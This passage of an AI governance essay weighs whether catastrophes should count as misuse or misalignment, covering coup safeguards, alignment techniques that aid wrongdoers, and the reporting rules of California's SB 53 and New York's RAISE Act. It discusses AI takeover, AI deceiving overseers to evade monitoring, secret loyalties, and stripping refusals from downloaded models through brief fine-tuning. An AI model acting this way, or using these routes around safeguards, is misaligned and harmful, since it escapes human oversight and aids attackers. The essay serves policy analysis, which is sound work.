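Forethought also recommends that governments require armies to buy AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. If a coup takes a tenth of an army's AI systems and no officer may command more than 2 percent, the general needs four accomplices, any of whom could report him. This limit does little against a misaligned AI, which could ignore it if the same system ran in every unit. Using several suppliers helps more, because a flaw in one company's training need not affect the others. The misalignment office would therefore favor using several suppliers but might not see the point of the limit on command.

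Shared oversight means that several independent groups know what an AI company can do and have some power to stop it. Forethought wants companies to inform many of their own employees, government officials, auditors, and legislators from all the major parties. It also suggests contracts that give the government and the company each a veto over especially dangerous projects. Shared oversight would also help the misalignment office, because an AI trying to manipulate its overseers would have to deceive more people. But that office might think a panel of technical experts is enough, without legislators from the opposition party.

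Measures against alliances can make releases easier. The risk of a coup is very high if only one person has a dangerous capability, such as an AI that designs weapons, but giving it to everybody also gives it to terrorists. Forethought recommends sharing such capabilities with several trusted groups, and adjusting access for each capability. Few people should have access to military AI, but more than one government body should oversee it. The people who defend critical computer systems should get hacking abilities before anyone else. Most AI that gives strategic advice should be widely available, so that no one group has a large advantage.

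A powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to a coup. Forethought accepts this, but replies that some protections take more than one person to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. This reply is more convincing for a general than for a head of state, because a general can't repeal a limit on his own command, while a popular president in an international crisis might persuade the legislature to lift one.

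### Measures that work against both people and AI

If most of the useful safeguards worked equally well against human plotters and misaligned AI, the label would matter little. In the online discussion of Forethought's report in April 2025, one participant argued that work against human takeover does not typically increase the risk of AI takeover, and listed measures that reduce both:

- audits of a model's alignment
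- security against tampering with weights
- obstacles to insiders planting secret loyalties, which would also make it harder for a misaligned AI to pass its aims on to later models
- refusals, monitoring and other limits on what an AI can do
- clear rules for how AI should behave in government and the military
- openness about what AI systems can do and what companies use large amounts of computing power for

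The participant was less certain about openness. Someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that openness would hinder that company.

The list supports Ngo's argument in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that much of the technical work overlaps. But its measures are designed to prevent coups, and nearly all of them concern AI companies, governments and armies. It doesn't include customer checks by companies that rent out chips, or penalties for releasing an agent, so a ministry that adopted the whole list would do much more to stop the general from staging a coup than to stop the man from releasing an agent.

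The participant also admitted that combining a country's AI development into a single project is an exception, since it would probably increase the risk of human takeover but reduce the risk from misaligned AI. A single project has no domestic rival to race against, and Forethought agrees that such a project could spend more on safety and guard its weights better. But its staff would also know far more about planting and detecting secret loyalties than anyone outside. There would be no equally capable company whose AI could monitor the project's systems, and the army would depend on one supplier.

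In the earlier 50-point example, suppose that a single project prevents 10 of the 34 AI takeovers that no human wanted, but doubles the 8 alliances and the 4 catastrophes in which people use an obedient AI. The total rises from 50 points to 52. But a ministry that counts every case in which no person is in control at the end as misalignment would see misalignment fall from 46 points to 44, and its misalignment office could report a success. An office judged only on the misalignment count could therefore recommend a single project even when it made things worse. These numbers are invented, so they don't show that a single project is a bad idea.

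### When alignment research helps a wrongdoer

The misalignment office would also spend heavily on alignment research, which could do more harm than leaving a safeguard unfunded. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some alignment techniques make catastrophic misuse easier, and they point out that an AI with no alignment training is too unpredictable to use in a complicated plan.

They discuss two kinds of technique. In the first, learning from feedback, people or another AI rate a model's answers, and training moves the model toward answers that get high ratings. This makes the model more helpful and honest, which is also useful to someone who wants accurate instructions for a weapon. Training a model to be harmless teaches it to refuse such requests, but a small amount of further training can undo this. The man could download a model, strip out its refusals and keep the helpfulness that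 its developer paid for. The developers of constitutional AI, a version of this technique in which an AI gives the ratings, acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train.

In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then strengthen or weaken them. The same method can make a model more or less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so only the developer can use it on a private model, but anyone can use it on a published or stolen one.

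Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think two other kinds of research, robustness and control, need not have this drawback. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behavior stable when it receives strange or hostile inputs. It doesn't give the model new goals, so it offers a wrongdoer no direct way to redirect the model, and it could block the tricks people use to get around refusals. Control research looks for ways to use an AI safely even if it is misaligned, for example by monitoring it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would like more research that reduces the risk of takeover without giving anyone precise control over what an AI does.

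Robustness may carry more risk than this suggests. A chief executive whose AI systems are secretly loyal to him would also want them to resist interference. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that a perfectly robust AI with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. They also call their conclusions speculative and examine only a few techniques. The argument about feedback is strongest for published models, because a company can still watch how people use a private model.

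Alignment research is still worth doing. If it succeeded completely, every AI in the 50-point example would obey the people directing it, and the 34 unwanted takeovers would disappear. In the 12 release and alliance futures, however, somebody would still want harm or power and would now have an obedient AI. The general who would otherwise lose power after eight months might keep it for life. If all 12 of these futures still ended in catastrophe, the total would fall from 50 points to 16, ignoring any new misuse in the other 34. That would be an enormous improvement, but people would cause all 16 of the remaining catastrophes with AI that obeyed them.

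Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise say that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they increase misuse. They recommend that papers on alignment briefly assess whether the technique could help malicious people, and that safety tests cover misuse by a model's own designers and by people who steal it. Both take little effort, but an office that never thinks about misuse would be unlikely to ask for either.

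### Weak wrongdoers and powerful ones

Moving the mixed cases to the misuse office would not solve the problem by itself. In *Two different meanings of “misuse”*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris separates two dangers that need different remedies. AI could give weak groups the means to do terrible harm, or it could give already powerful people much more power over everyone else.

The standard example of a weak group is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried hard to make biological weapons and failed. A similar group today might succeed with help from AI. Developers can make this less likely by training models to refuse to help with such weapons and by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data.

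These measures do little to stop the head of an AI company who wants to rule a country, or a government that takes over a company's models. Both are authorized to use the models, so they don't need to trick or steal them. Shlegeris instead recommends openness and better governance, so that a tiny group can't act without others finding out. He complains that people often talk as if they were dealing with both unauthorized and authorized misuse but propose remedies only for the unauthorized kind, which leads to too little spending on the other.

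Refusals may still slow down a chief executive who wants help with a coup. If the ordinary version of a model won't help, he needs a version without refusals. The company can require several people to approve access to that version, but this works only if the rule is in place and he can't change it.

Anthropic's policy proposals show how easily the second danger, a seizure of power by people, can be left out. They list four risks that developers should test for: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The proposed security against insiders would make it harder to tamper with a model in secret, but developers would not have to test whether their models would help with a coup.

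For the same reason, a misuse office focused mainly on terrorists might handle the man well and do nothing about the general. Whichever office gets the mixed cases needs to know whether the wrongdoer is an outsider who downloaded an AI or someone who gives the orders.

### Whether a halt would cover everything

An alignment pessimist can reply that the count hides nothing important. If governments stopped the development of superhuman AI, nobody could release such an AI and no general could ally with it. The pessimist already wants governments to do this to prevent misalignment, so reclassifying the cases as misuse would not change the pessimist's recommendation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also include slowing the most dangerous development among the social measures they think could reduce both misuse and misalignment risks.

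This is a good reply about AI systems that don't exist yet. But nobody has agreed to a halt, and until somebody does, the argument doesn't help a company decide whether to publish a model this month, or an army decide how many drones one officer may command. A ministry that supports a halt may still need to answer both questions.

A halt also can't take back models that people have already downloaded. If governments agreed to a halt in 2028, an agent built on a model published in 2027 would still work, and people could keep improving the software around it. As training methods become more efficient, building a model of a given ability will take less hardware, so inspectors will have to watch more places. Customer checks, security and defenses against epidemics would remain useful under a halt, and some of them would help enforce it.

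Pessimists might answer that these measures save few lives if a superintelligence kills everyone soon afterwards. How many they save depends on the replacement rate, however the risks are labelled. But warnings about people misusing AI may also help bring about a halt to its development. Davidson suggests that if the risk of AI takeover doesn't persuade governments to slow down, for instance because they see no strong evidence of misalignment, the risk of coups might. Pessimists who classify every coup as misalignment give up that argument.

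### Two state laws and a deliberate release

The label would matter even more if a law required developers to report misuse but not misalignment, or the reverse. Two state laws mostly avoid this: California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's legislators wrote that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", but the definitions use neither term.

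The text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

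- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Morrison Foerster's law firm comparison, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, confirms that New York uses the same definition, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026). An earlier text of the act, also published by the Senate, had developers test in the same procedure whether a model could be misused and whether it could evade control.

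The man's epidemic fits the first two descriptions, so lawyers wouldn't need to settle whether an agent evades the control of a user who never tried to control it.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights or tampering with them that results in death or injury, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The table applies these definitions to an outsider who deliberately releases an agent. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

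| What the outsider does | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| Steals a frontier model and releases it, and someone is injured as a result | Yes |
| Steals a frontier model and releases it, but nobody is hurt yet | Probably not |
| Downloads a published frontier model, and the agent murders 60 people | Probably |
| Downloads a published frontier model, and the agent murders 10 people and does little other damage | Only if this is a loss of control |
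| Downloads a smaller model, whatever the agent does | No |

The label matters in the case with 10 deaths. Neither law defines loss of control, so the developer has to decide whether anyone can lose control of an agent that its user never meant to control. An early warning would be most useful in the case where nobody is hurt yet, because the agent may still be on only a few machines. Anthropic proposes making any theft of a covered model's weights reportable, whether or not it leads to an injury.

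The last row may be the most important. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the best self-copying model in the experiments by Air and colleagues, would need more than 600 trillion training tokens to count as a frontier model. Developers of open-weight models usually report using tens of trillions, so a model of this size almost certainly falls outside both laws. California's legislators foresaw this problem and wrote that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require more legislation.

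The outsider has no duties under either law, because only someone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. Removing the refusals from a downloaded model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to qualify. Prosecutors would have to charge him under ordinary criminal law, which the RAISE Act leaves intact. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), the Act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

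The two states also set different deadlines for reporting an incident. California gives developers 15 days from discovering it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe one has happened. An agent that copied itself once an hour could make 72 copies before the New York deadline and 360 before the Californian one. In both states, developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

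The two laws' definitions are weakest for a powerful person whose AI obeys, which is misuse under every classification rule. On the night of the coup, the general supervises the drones himself, and they use no weapons of mass destruction. If they obey him, hundreds of deaths might not count as a catastrophic risk under either law, because a human oversees the killing and nobody has lost control. When the AI removes him eight months later, his death alone could be a reportable loss of control. New York's definition of a "person" also leaves out government bodies, so a state project like Nathan Reeves's would not be a frontier developer there.

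European rules are also uneven. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the European Union's AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents. The voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models requires much more, including extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect against hacking. But the code can do little about a releaser who is not a developer and has already downloaded a model.

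Starting in 2027, California will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it reviews, and New York will do the same from 2028. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include whether a person wanted the harm or whether anyone could still stop the AI. Unless developers volunteer this information, readers of the summaries won't be able to tell a deliberate release from an accident, whichever rule they apply.
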